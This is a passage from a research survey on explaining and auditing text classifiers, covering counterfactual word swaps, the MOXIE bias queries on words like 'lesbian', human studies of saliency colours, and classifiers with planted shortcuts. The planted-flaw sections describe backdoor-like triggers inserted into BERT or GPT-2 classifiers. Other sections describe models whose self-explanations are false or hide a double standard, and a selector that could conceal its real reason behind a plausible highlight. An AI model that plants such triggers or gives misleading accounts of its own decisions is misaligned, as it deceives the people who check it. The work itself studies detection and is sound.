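Replacing "slow" with "gripping" in "The plot was slow" changes the invented classifier's label to positive. Replacing it with "fictional", which has zero weight, does the same. Both replacements change one word and leave a natural sentence.

The classifier starts from +0.5, so it calls a review positive unless it finds a criticism. A requester who sees only "fictional" might guess this. One who sees only "gripping" might guess instead that the classifier needs praise before it will call a review positive, and would then wrongly predict a negative label for "The film was in French", a neutral review whose words all have zero weight. MOXIE's ranking puts the most extreme candidates at the top, so the requester would be more likely to see "gripping".

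The suggestion to replace "couldn't" with "could" is ambiguous in the same way. The classifier may have learned how negation changes a sentence, or it may treat "n't" as a bad sign wherever it occurs. Trying "could not" would help to separate these possibilities.

Wu and colleagues found a similar puzzle with a classifier that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence was about a woman holding a baby by a window. When the second was "This woman isn't looking out the window", the classifier wrongly answered "contradiction". With "is not" in place of "isn't", it correctly answered "neutral". This difference did not hold more generally. When Wu and colleagues added negations to a random set of 895 examples that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral, both forms changed the label to "contradiction" about 43% of the time.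 Negations with "no", as in "No woman is looking out the window", did so 93% of the time.

### Evidence from people

Wu and colleagues also tested people, using a classifier that judges whether two questions are duplicates. The classifier was 98% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. They computed importance scores with SHAP, which, like LIME, hides words and measures how the output changes. "Friend" in the second question got a low score, but changing it to "woman" changed the label. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" didn't change the label, even though "in depression" had a high score.

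Polyjuice searches for such surprises. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes that Polyjuice generates sentences without reference to the classifier and only afterwards uses the classifier's outputs to select among them. Polyjuice can therefore show the classifier's actual label for each sentence, whereas MOXIE shows an estimate. For the study, Wu and colleagues selected sentences whose labels differed from what a reader would expect from the SHAP scores.

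Thirteen graduate students with experience in explaining models took part. For each pair of questions, they saw the label and the SHAP scores, wrote up to ten variations of their own, and saw how the classifier labelled them. They then predicted the classifier's label for six new variations. Four came from Polyjuice, two random and two surprising, and two came from other graduate students who had tried to write surprising ones by hand. On Polyjuice's surprising variations, the participants were wrong 45% of the time (±6 points), so they did little better than guessing.

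The participants' own experiments may explain why. In 84% of the variations they wrote, they changed a word with one of the highest scores, so they learned little about the other words. They also generalised too readily. One participant found a valid counterfactual by replacing "help" with "play with", which changed the label, but then wrongly expected "find" to change it too.

This is good evidence that importance scores leave large gaps in what even experienced people know about a classifier. But the error rate is partly due to how the sentences were selected, since they contradicted scores that the participants had just read. Wu and colleagues conclude that displaying such sentences would add information that users lack. That must be true for the displayed sentences, but the study didn't test whether seeing them as explanations helps people predict the labels of other sentences. Someone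 who learns that replacing a word with "woman" changes the label may still not know whether "colleague" would change it too. An experimenter could test this by showing the surprising variations to half the participants and then asking everyone to predict the labels of a new set.

Other studies of counterfactual texts collected opinions. In *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021), 75 volunteers with backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics compared explanations from several programs without knowing which program had produced each one. They found the paper's own program, CAT, significantly more usable than another program, GYC. Wang and colleagues had three people rate, on a six-point scale, how sufficiently rewrites of ten news texts explained the classifier's decision. Their method averaged 5.1, while two older methods averaged 2.8 and 3.3.

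Such ratings measure plausibility. The older methods also often failed to change the label, and the raters may simply have rated those failures lower. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small and say that user studies of counterfactuals are uncommon. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also describes such studies as uncommon, and it presents an online experiment in which people estimate house prices with the help of counterfactual explanations. The experiment assigns participants to different kinds of explanation and measures their understanding, a design that would also suit text classifiers.

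Studies with people more often use changed texts to test participants' understanding of a model than to explain the model to them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, participants read a language model's verbal explanation of one answer and then predict its answers to altered questions. This tests the verbal explanation, but not whether the altered questions would themselves have taught participants anything.

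### Counterfactuals for language models

*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether writing its own counterfactual helps a language model name the words behind its label. In the plain version, the model labelled a review and listed its most important words. In the counterfactual version, the model first rewrote the review with as few edits as possible to reverse the label, then labelled the rewrite to check that this had worked, and then listed the important words with both texts available. To score a list, the researchers masked the listed words, asked the model to fill the gaps to reverse the label, and counted how often it succeeded.

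The test used 100 reviews from each of three collections, two language models and lists of up to five words, which gave 16 comparisons. The counterfactual version did better in 11 and equally well in 5. The gains were typically about two reviews in a hundred, and the largest was eight. The test favours the counterfactual version, because the model has just seen which edits reverse the label and the score depends on reversing it again. The result is therefore better evidence that the model can find words whose replacement changes the label than that it can identify the words that produced the original label.

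In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) explain labels given to generated text. A language model responds to a prompt, a separate classifier labels the response, and the researchers look for the words in the prompt that led to the label. Because the same prompt can produce a different response each time, they run it repeatedly. They count a set of words as an explanation if masking all of them brings the score, such as the share of runs with a given label, below a chosen threshold, and masking only some of them does not.

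A small model called OLMo wrote articles from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", and the classifier labelled them right-leaning in 8 of 10 runs. Masking any one of "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced this to none, and masking either "challenges" or "to" reduced it to one. Each of these five words is therefore a complete explanation under the definition. The effect of masking "Trump" suggests that the subject of the headline matters, but masking "to" had nearly the same effect, which suggests that almost any damage to the headline might change the label.

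The method is less reliable for rare outputs. One prompt led OLMo to write a toxic text in 6 of 100 runs, and a replacement word passed if it brought that count below 5. If the true rate is 6%, another 100 runs of the unchanged prompt would give fewer than 5 toxic texts about 28% of the time, so a word could pass without having any effect. The words reported for this prompt brought the count down to 0 or 1, which is more convincing, but the program had tried every word and reported the five with the lowest counts.

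Goethals and colleagues show that explanations collected from many prompts can help predict a model's output on new ones. They took the 20 words that appeared most disproportionately in the explanations of right-leaning articles and found 100 new headlines rich in them. OLMo's articles for these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, against 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. Rewording of any kind may account for some of that drop. In a separate test on story prompts, paraphrasing the sentences the method picked out lowered the average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences also lowered it, to 0.31.

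Neither of these papers tested people. Goethals and colleagues maintain that their explanations are correct, but they say an explanation's usefulness depends on who wants it and why, and they call for user studies.

An experiment in *Would this change your answer?* came closer to such a test, with language models as the readers. The researchers trained two models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. Weaker readers predicted the models' behaviour better with these explanations than without them, but stronger readers did worse. False counterfactuals can evidently mislead even capable readers. MOXIE's top-ten lists also contain false counterfactuals, about one in ten in the median context, but running the classifier on all ten proposals would be enough to remove them before the requester sees the list.

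## Searching a sentiment classifier for bias against words

A word replacement that changes one text's label may reflect a wider pattern in the classifier. Kumar and colleagues introduce MOXIE with the sentence "he played a homosexual character", which a film-review classifier labels negative. Replacing "homosexual" with "straight" makes the label positive. The sentence describes a role and gives no opinion of the film, so a requester might well ask whether "homosexual" makes negative labels more likely in general. MOXIE tests both words in thousands of stored contexts and counts those in which only one of them leads to a negative label.

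### The query on "straight" and "lesbian"

The requester names a control word, such as "straight", and a probe word, such as "lesbian". The contexts are film-review texts with one adjective masked. They come from the collection that Kumar and colleagues had already used to train both the classifier and the student, the model that imitates it. A context counts as evidence of bias against the probe word if it meets three conditions:

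1. The classifier labels the original text positive.
2. The student predicts a positive label with the control word.
3. The student predicts a negative label with the probe word.

For example, "I have cool friends" would count if the classifier labeled it positive and the student predicted a positive label for "I have straight friends" but a negative one for "I have lesbian friends".

The collection contains 81,435 adjective contexts, of which 29,885 remain after filtering. The filter first drops texts that the classifier doesn't label positive. It then drops contexts that reverse the effect of a word, such as the gap left by "bad" in "The movie is not bad". To find these, the student predicts the label with each of ten strongly positive adjectives, such as "marvelous", and six strongly negative ones, such as "dreadful", in the gap. The filter removes a context if a positive adjective gives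 a negative label and a negative adjective gives a positive one. It also removes any context in which the student predicts that no adjective would change the label.

In 709 of the remaining contexts, the student predicted a positive label with "straight" and a negative one with "lesbian". It predicted the reverse in only 18. The bias score is therefore a predicted net loss of 691 positive labels in 29,885 contexts, or 2.3 percentage points. The figure would be lower for ordinary text, where fewer labels depend on a single adjective. Many texts in the collection are overlapping fragments of the same sentences, so the 709 contexts are not independent.

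In the paper's sample dialogue, the system answers that there are "a large number of contexts" of this kind and lists a few. It doesn't say how many contexts it searched, so a requester couldn't tell whether it found 709 out of a thousand or out of thirty thousand.

Kumar and colleagues report that the query takes less than a second on one graphics processor, about 450 times faster than running the classifier itself, which would therefore take less than eight minutes. But before the first query, the system has to run the classifier and the student's context processor on every masked text. That takes at least as many runs of a large network as testing one pair of words directly in every context. The student therefore saves time only from the second pair onward, and the saving matters only to someone who wants to test many pairs.

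### How many of the 709 contexts hold up

The student's prediction for each context has two halves, one for each word, and the classifier can check both. Kumar and colleagues found that the student was right on 65.16% of the "straight" halves and 75.88% of the "lesbian" halves, which is 462 and 538 of the 709 contexts. They don't report how often it was right on both, and a context shows the predicted bias only if both halves are right. If $c$ is the number of such contexts, then

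$$462+538-709 \;\le\; c \;\le\; 462$$

The lower limit, 291, applies if no context has both kinds of error. The upper limit applies if every context with an error on "lesbian" also has one on "straight". Therefore, between 41% and 65% of the claimed contexts are confirmed cases.

The classifier labels 462 of the 709 texts positive with "straight" and 171 with "lesbian". Replacing "straight" with "lesbian" therefore reduces the number of positive labels by 291, however many texts it labels positive in both versions. This large difference comes from the classifier itself, regardless of the student's faults.

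The researchers also checked the 100 contexts about which the student was most confident, for this pair and three others. The last column, which gives the possible range for both halves, follows from their figures:

| Probe word | "Straight" half right | Probe half right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| lesbian | 67 | 90 | 57 to 67 |
| gay | 61 | 93 | 54 to 61 |
| bisexual | 68 | 82 | 50 to 68 |
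| transsexual | 69 | 85 | 54 to 69 |

For "lesbian", selecting the most confident contexts improves the probe half from 76% to 90%, but the "straight" half only from 65% to 67%. The classifier therefore also gives a negative label with "straight" in a third of these contexts. The original adjective probably made the text positive, and many neutral replacements would have removed that label. A requester would be wrong to read such a context as an example of prejudice.

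Kumar and colleagues conclude that the student can make reliable bias predictions. As with the replacement words, they say its accuracy is better than chance but don't give a figure for chance. "Reliable" is too strong for a list on which as many as six entries in ten may be wrong. Here too, though, running the classifier on every proposal would remove the wrong ones within seconds.

The 18 contexts in which the student predicted a difference in the other direction weren't checked, but even if all of them are genuine, the net loss only falls from 291 to 273. The 29,158 contexts in which it predicted no difference are a larger problem. If it was wrong about just 1% of them, it missed about as many differences as the check confirmed, and those could favour either word. Finding the classifier's true bias score would require running it on all the contexts.

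### Words that nobody suspects

The requester in Amazon's example can ask about bias against a trait or social group, but the pairwise query needs two specific words. Before the system can run the test, someone has to suspect that the classifier is biased against the word "lesbian" and choose a suitable word to compare it with.

The student is fast enough to relax this requirement. At less than a second per pair, it could test all 3,394 adjectives in its vocabulary in under an hour and rank them by how many positive labels they lose. But the top of that list would consist of words like "dreadful", for which negative labels are justified. A person would still have to pick out the words for which they aren't.

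Some harmful words would be hard to recognise even then. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a flaw in a film-review classifier built on the language model GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones, affecting about 0.3% of the collection. The classifier then correctly labelled 70% of negative test reviews with their original names, but only 33% when they contained the name from the positive reviews. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, it mislabelled every test review containing the name linked to the opposite opinion. A bias query on the two names would expose this flaw, but only if the requester thought to try them.

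Importance scores might help here, because people don't have to guess in advance which word the classifier is biased against. If the actor's name is responsible for a label, it should receive a high score in any review that mentions it. Experimenters can test this by planting a flaw in the classifier, because they then know which word should score high.

### Planted flaws in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a procedure for such tests. They took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and enlarged each by 20% with altered copies of its own texts. The copies contained invented tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that determined the label regardless of the rest of the text. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, the token did so only if a second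 token was also present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

Bastings and colleagues first confirmed that the classifiers had learned to use the planted tokens. On new texts where only those tokens could predict the label, the classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original collections were right half the time. The planted tokens were therefore the ones that should rank highest. The researchers then measured what share of the top-ranked tokens, one or two depending on the flaw, were planted.

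The results depended heavily on details that a requester would never see. For BERT, a widely used language model, the best score was the length of a token's gradient at the text itself. It reached 99% or more in seven of the nine combinations of text collection and flaw, and 87% in the worst. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced this to between 34% and 46%. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, the gradient's length was right only about half the time in most combinations.

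Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros found 29% to 59% of the planted tokens in BERT. LIME found 98% to 100% of the planted tokens for single-token flaws, but 59% to 88% for two-token flaws. A low percentage can mean that a planted token is far down the ranking. With the averaged gradient on the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to go through more than 40 tokens to reach a single planted one.

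Bastings and colleagues tested, without participants, whether scores accurately describe the classifier. A highlighted "#0" would look odd to anyone, but a highlighted actor's name in a film review would not. In their example review, one method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest and a fourth gives it a middling one. They point out that a developer who suspected the classifier of relying on names wouldn't know what to conclude.

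### Whether people notice a planted flaw

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did test people, using image classifiers. They trained some classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore all three. In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, the task was to say whether a classifier of dog breeds was fit for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The experimenters warned only one group about possible flaws. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap of important pixels, a score for how much a named concept mattered, or the training images with the most influence. The median answers were:

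| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation enabled unwarned participants to reject the flawed classifier, and that only the concept score enabled warned participants to do so. They are right about rejection, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. But the heatmaps may have made unwarned participants somewhat more cautious, because those with heatmaps rated the flawed classifier below the sound one, while those without explanations did not. The medians are too coarse to settle this. Warned participants without explanations rated the flawed classifier higher than the sound one, which suggests that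 a one-point difference can arise by chance.

The concept score, like MOXIE's bias query, works only if someone names the word or concept they suspect. Its success with warned participants fits the researchers' direct comparison of the explanations, in which a heatmap could reveal the hospital tag if the picture contained one but otherwise gave little sign that anything was wrong with the classifier. For text, this would mean that a requester who inspects the importance scores of a hundred reviews has almost no chance of discovering the flaw if none of the reviews mentions the planted actor.

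Heatmaps could also lead people to suspect a sound classifier, because some highlighted the tag even when the classifier ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each heatmap by its similarity to one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. In the dog-breed task, heatmaps from one simple gradient method scored 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the classifier that ignored it.

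*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare kinds of explanation when the flaw is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses software instead of a person to look for anomalies. Its scores divide responsibility for a label between an image and its accompanying text, and it flags inputs whose division is unusual compared with a reference population. In tests with planted flaws, the method caught every flaw in the image and 73.8% of those in the text, with no false alarms. The pools held only 10 or 15 inputs per group, so the true false-alarm rate could be several per cent. With a looser threshold, the measured rate was between 4% and 7%.

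### Importance scores as a sign of unfairness

A planted token is a simpler target than a prejudice that a classifier has picked up by itself. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied the second kind in classifiers that detect hate speech. They defined the unfairness of one prediction as the change in the classifier's confidence when the text refers to a different group:

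$$U(x)=\Big|\,f(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g'} f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\Big|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label, $x^{(g')}$ is the same text with the group word replaced by one for group $g'$, and $k$ is the number of other groups. The researchers then checked whether the group word's importance score, which can be computed without replacing any words, rises and falls with $U$.

Some scores do correlate with unfairness. With a BERT classifier and words about race, the change in output after hiding the word had a correlation of 0.66 with unfairness when the researchers ignored the sign of the change. The averaged gradient, which had also failed to find planted tokens, had a correlation of only 0.06. With the newer language model Qwen3-4B, the best correlation was only 0.32. Scores that did well on erasure tests of faithfulness did not consistently correlate better with unfairness.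 Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is that erasure measures the effect of removing a word, while unfairness concerns the effect of replacing it with another.

They also tried using the scores to pick the fairest of several classifiers by choosing the one that gave group words the least importance. No score consistently did as well as swapping the group words in a few hundred validation texts and measuring the unfairness directly. This supports computing bias separately from importance, as MOXIE does, and checking bias on the classifier itself wherever that is practical.

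In a small study, Wang and colleagues asked six annotators to judge 48 predictions with the help of six kinds of importance score. The annotators rated how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. When they used the kind of score they found easiest to interpret (an average of 3.2 out of 5), their bias ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with actual unfairness. With the kind they found hardest (2.3), the correlation was 0.40, close to the best result of 0.43. With so few texts, the exact order means little, but the results are a clear reason not to choose an explanation by how easy people find it to interpret. The study also doesn't show that any of the scores helped, because no annotators rated bias from the text and label alone. Some of the correlation may come from people's guesses about which comments a classifier would handle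 unfairly.

### Scoring the words around the group word

Another kind of bias score covers the rest of the sentence. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models*, used pairs of sentences that differ only in a group word, such as "Mr. Reyes always reprimands his female helper" and the same sentence with "male". They worked with language models, which predict words, and not with classifiers. Some of these models find the stereotyped version more probable, and the score is meant to show which of the shared words are responsible. The researchers mask a shared word $u$ in both sentences and compare the model's predictions for the gap:

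$$b(u)=\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{more}}\,\|\,G)}-\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{less}}\,\|\,G)}$$

$P_{\text{more}}$ and $P_{\text{less}}$ are the predicted probabilities of all words in the more and less stereotyped sentence, and $G$ gives the actual word a probability of 1. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Because $G$ gives all the probability to one word, each distance depends only on the predicted probability of that word. A negative score therefore means only that the word is more probable in the more stereotyped sentence. If its probability is 0.9 there and 0.75 in the other sentence, the score is −0.14 (with logarithms to base 2).

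In the sentence about Mr. Reyes, a model trained on Filipino text gave the largest score, +0.0078, to "ang", a grammatical marker. "Reprimands" scored −0.0065 and "helper" −0.0032, and all the scores together nearly cancel out. Gamboa and colleagues suggest from "reprimands" and "helper" that the model may associate subordinate roles with women. In a second example, about a promiscuous man who is either gay or straight, their table gives −0.040 for the word "and", but they name the word for "fornicating", at −0.0315, as the strongest influence towards bias.

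The formula works as designed in both cases, but its scores are easy to misinterpret. It is natural to see a stereotype in "fornicating" and overlook "and". A requester would probably do the same, though Gamboa and colleagues didn't test how people interpret the scores.

### Unfairness or a difference in meaning

A difference between two words is not always unfair. If a requester compared "gripping" with "slow", MOXIE would find many contexts where the two differ, but those differences wouldn't be unfair. Kumar and colleagues therefore ask for words that shouldn't change the meaning for the task when swapped. The requester has to make that judgement, because the student can only count the contexts where the words differ.

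"Straight" and "lesbian" come close to meeting the condition, since neither is an opinion about a film. But "straight" can also mean honest or direct, and some of the contexts invite that reading. Published examples include "almost every lesbian facet of production", which makes little sense with either word, and "the bisexual lives of the characters in his film", where the swap changes only the orientation. The second is much more troubling, but both count equally towards the total. It would help to add "heterosexual" and a few unrelated adjectives, such as "married", as further control words. If "lesbian" lost positive labels against all of them, the other senses of "straight" could not explain the result.

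The classifier is supposed to label the reviewer's opinion of a film, so the word "lesbian" shouldn't push praise for a film with lesbian characters toward a negative label. The bias would be unjustified even if it came from training data in which reviews containing the word were more often negative.

Bias is easier to identify when the correct label is known to be the same for both words. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from a published test for hate-speech detectors. Each template appears with seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, and its correct label is the same for all of them, so any difference in a model's labels between groups is an error. All four language models they tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%. But two of them missed hateful statements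 about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

The models also explained their labels. One model missed the hatred of women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited group membership for at least one other group in the same template. Someone who read only the explanation about women might have found it reasonable, because seeing the double standard requires comparing it with the other explanations.

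Wang and Song's templates also show how differences in meaning can look like bias. In the full test, the models seemed to raise more false alarms for some groups than for others. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared the same sentences across groups. The false alarms came largely from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group now use for themselves, which the test includes for only some groups. Flagging reclaimed slurs is still a fault, but a different one from treating every mention of a group as hateful.

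"Queer" has this kind of history, and it is the only word for which MOXIE found nothing. Among nearly 30,000 contexts, the student predicted none in which "straight" would lead to a positive label and "queer" to a negative one. Kumar and colleagues presume this is because "queer" has additional meanings. These might make its effect vary from one context to another, but they don't explain why it never does worse than "straight".

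The student may also be wrong about this word. The researchers check only the contexts that the student proposes, and here it proposed none, so the zero is the only result in the comparison that they never tested. A requester would probably take it to mean that the classifier is not biased against the word. Running the classifier with both words in all the stored contexts would show within minutes whether that is true. If the results differed, someone would have to read those contexts to see which sense of "queer" the classifier had penalised.

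## How people read highlighted words

Even an accurate score can mislead a requester. Importance scores usually appear as colours, and the requester has to judge from them how much each word mattered. Schuff and colleagues tested whether anything besides colour affects that judgement.

### Random colours on real reviews

In one study, 50 people recruited through the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk each saw the same 150 short sentences from online reviews. Every word had a background between white and deep red, which supposedly showed how important the word was to an AI judging the review's sentiment. For one word in each sentence, participants answered a question such as "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'Don' was to the model?" This produced 7,500 ratings.

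The researchers drew the colour scores at random for each participant instead of taking them from a real model, so long words were on average no redder than short ones, and words of praise were no redder than punctuation. No single rating is correct for a particular shade of red, but the same shade should get the same rating on any word. If long words still get higher ratings, the difference must come from the readers. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of a word or sentence changed the ratings when the other features stayed the same, allowing for participants who gave high ratings in general.

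Colour had by far the largest effect on importance ratings, so people mostly followed the display. But for the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were also higher in short sentences, later in the experiment, and for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, and lower when other words in the sentence were redder. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words get higher ratings because the coloured area behind them is larger, and that emotional words do because people partly answer an easier question, which is what would matter to them if they were judging the review.

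The paper shows most of these effects as curves, without giving their size in rating points, but its second experiment allows some estimates. In that experiment, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences, supposedly coloured by a fact-checking system. Words entirely in capitals scored 1.91 higher than lower-case words on the statistical model's internal scale, and words with a capital first letter scored 0.41 higher. One step on the seven-point rating scale covers about 1.7 of these units on average, so the first difference is roughly one point and the second a quarter of a point. The estimate for words entirely in capitals is very uncertain, ranging from almost zero to two points. Expressions of time, such as "today", were rated about one point higher than punctuation marks of the same colour.

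### A red full stop

One sentence in the first experiment, "Room was amazing .", had its full stop highlighted in red. A participant noticed the colour but overruled it, rating the full stop 3 and explaining that they didn't see why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

Misreading the score lost no information here, because the score was random. But MOXIE gave the full stop in "holden caulfield did it better" an influence score of 0.93. Suppose that score is perfectly faithful and the classifier really does rely on the full stop. If a rating of 1 stands for a score of 0 and a rating of 7 for a score of 1, then 0.93 should be read as about 6.6. A requester who reads it as a 3 is treating it as a score of 0.33. They probably won't check how the classifier treats reviews without a full stop, and so will miss its reliance on the full stop. A test of faithfulness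 can't detect this misreading, because it compares the score with the classifier's behaviour and doesn't measure how the requester interprets the score.

Another participant rated words by ranking their shades. This person saw four shades of red in "Absolutely amazing job !", judged "Absolutely" to be the third darkest and gave it a 3. This method would give the same rating whether the four shades were nearly identical or far apart. The participant who had overruled the colour of the red full stop gave a very pale full stop in a different sentence the lowest rating, because it seemed to have no colour.

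### Which effects recur

For a third experiment, Schuff and colleagues recruited 60 new participants and replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. The same five researchers later repeated the rating task with sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. In this study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. The table shows which features had a statistically significant effect on ratings when the scores appeared as ordinary colours:

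| Feature | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Place in the series of sentences | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
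| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | – | no | – | – |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

Word length is the only feature that had an effect in every experiment. The effects that appeared only once may be specific to a language or task, or may be due to chance, since each experiment tested many features at once. Jacovi and colleagues state that they reproduced the effect of capital letters with both kinds of score, but their table for SHAP gives a p-value of 0.71, which is no evidence of an effect.

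### Neighbouring words

The Wikipedia study also tested whether the colour of one word affects how important its neighbour seems. In one sentence, about a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO", participants rated the importance of "York". With random scores, a darker "New" made a moderately red "York" seem more important, which Jacovi and colleagues call assimilation. An unrelated neighbour had the opposite effect, which they call contrast, so a deep red "since" made the same "York" seem less important. They counted two words as related if the words formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often.

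With SHAP scores, the only significant effect came from right-hand neighbours within a phrase, the one combination that had shown no effect with random scores. Jacovi and colleagues think this may be because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on one another. The SHAP group was also smaller. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a "proof of existence", and it supports only the claim that neighbours can affect how people read a score. A designer couldn't use these results to predict which neighbour will do so, or in which direction.

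They also raise doubts about whether software should keep showing a separate score for every word. With a single score for "New York", readers would not have to work out how the score is divided between the two words. MOXIE can already compute such scores, but the experiment did not test whether people would read them more accurately.

### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third experiment. Each participant saw 50 sentences in ordinary colours, 50 in corrected colours and 50 with a bar for each word instead of a colour. The bars were separate from the text and all had the same width, so a word's length did not affect the size of its bar. They also showed the top and bottom of the scale, whereas a reader of colours has to guess what the deepest possible red looks like.

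The corrected colours relied on the statistical model from the first experiment. For a word with score $s$ and features $x$, such as its length and the length of its sentence, the model predicts an impression of importance, $u(s,x)$. The predicted bias is the difference between this impression and the one the same score would make on a fixed reference word:

$$b=u(s,x)-u(s,x_{\text{ref}})$$

The program makes a word paler if $b$ is positive and redder if $b$ is negative. It goes through the sentence repeatedly, because changing one word's shade alters the ranks of the others. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", for example, it makes "thanks" paler and the dots redder. In most of the published examples, the model predicts that the procedure removes more than 80% of the bias.

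The ratings were less encouraging. Bars did succeed in removing any measurable effect of word length, but the word's frequency and the rank of its score still mattered. Unlike with ordinary colours, the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's place in the series also had significant effects. Ratings were about 0.4 points lower overall.

Corrected colours raised ratings by about 0.7 points and replaced the distortion from word length with a different one. Schuff and colleagues count it as a success that ratings no longer drifted during the experiment, but the drift with ordinary colours was not statistically significant here either (p = 0.26). Sentence length, emotional meaning and capital letters had significant effects with corrected colours but not with ordinary ones. The correction itself may have caused this, because it makes words in long sentences redder to offset a bias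 that the first group of participants had shown and the new group did not have.

On this evidence, bars are the better remedy, though users may not like them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study. A language model suggested a label for each article, and words were marked according to their attention weights, which are numbers computed inside the model that researchers sometimes use as importance scores. The experts rated the helpfulness of the marked words between 2.1 and 2.6 out of 5 when the marking was a background colour, but between 1.6 and 1.8 when it was a horizontal bar under each word. They also found the bars the most frustrating display. These figures are only a rough guide because the study had just five participants. They also measure satisfaction, so they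 don't contradict the finding that bars remove the effect of word length. Neither study tested simply printing the score next to each word.

### A highlight read as a reason

People can read the strength of a highlight correctly and still misunderstand what it measures. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked people medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group of 48, red shading marked the words the model was least sure of. The shading was meant to encourage caution, but this group agreed with the model 73% of the time, against 67% for a group without shading, and was no more accurate. The difference in agreement was only just significant, and the colours showed uncertainty, not importance. Still, the result suggests that a colour may not have the effect its designer intended.

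*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) offers a theory of how such misunderstandings arise with highlights. It starts from research on how people explain behaviour. An explanation such as "she drank the water because she was thirsty" gives a cause and also attributes a motive. People attribute motives very freely, and in a classic 1944 experiment they attributed them to animated geometric shapes. Someone who sees marked words in a text will likewise assume they were marked for a purpose.

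Readers can easily imagine two purposes for highlighted words. The words may be a summary, containing everything the classifier needed for its decision, or evidence, picked out afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. An importance score indicates neither purpose. For example, the −0.46 for "slow" in the invented film-review classifier is only a difference between two probabilities.

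Jacovi and Goldberg develop the argument with systems in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor receives only those words and chooses the label. The highlight is faithful in the sense that the predictor used nothing else, which seems to leave no room for misunderstanding. In their example, a review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but has also been trained to highlight the kinds of words people highlight. It may settle on a negative label because of "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". A reader will conclude that the system misunderstood a mild complaint, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the label.

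They also checked whether the choice of highlighted words could carry a hidden signal. For three systems of this kind, they trained another model to guess the label from the positions of the highlights alone. It was right 52% to 69% of the time on two collections of film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 35% to 42% of the time on news articles with four possible topics, where chance is 25%. They acknowledge that this shows only that the predictor could use the positions, not that it does.

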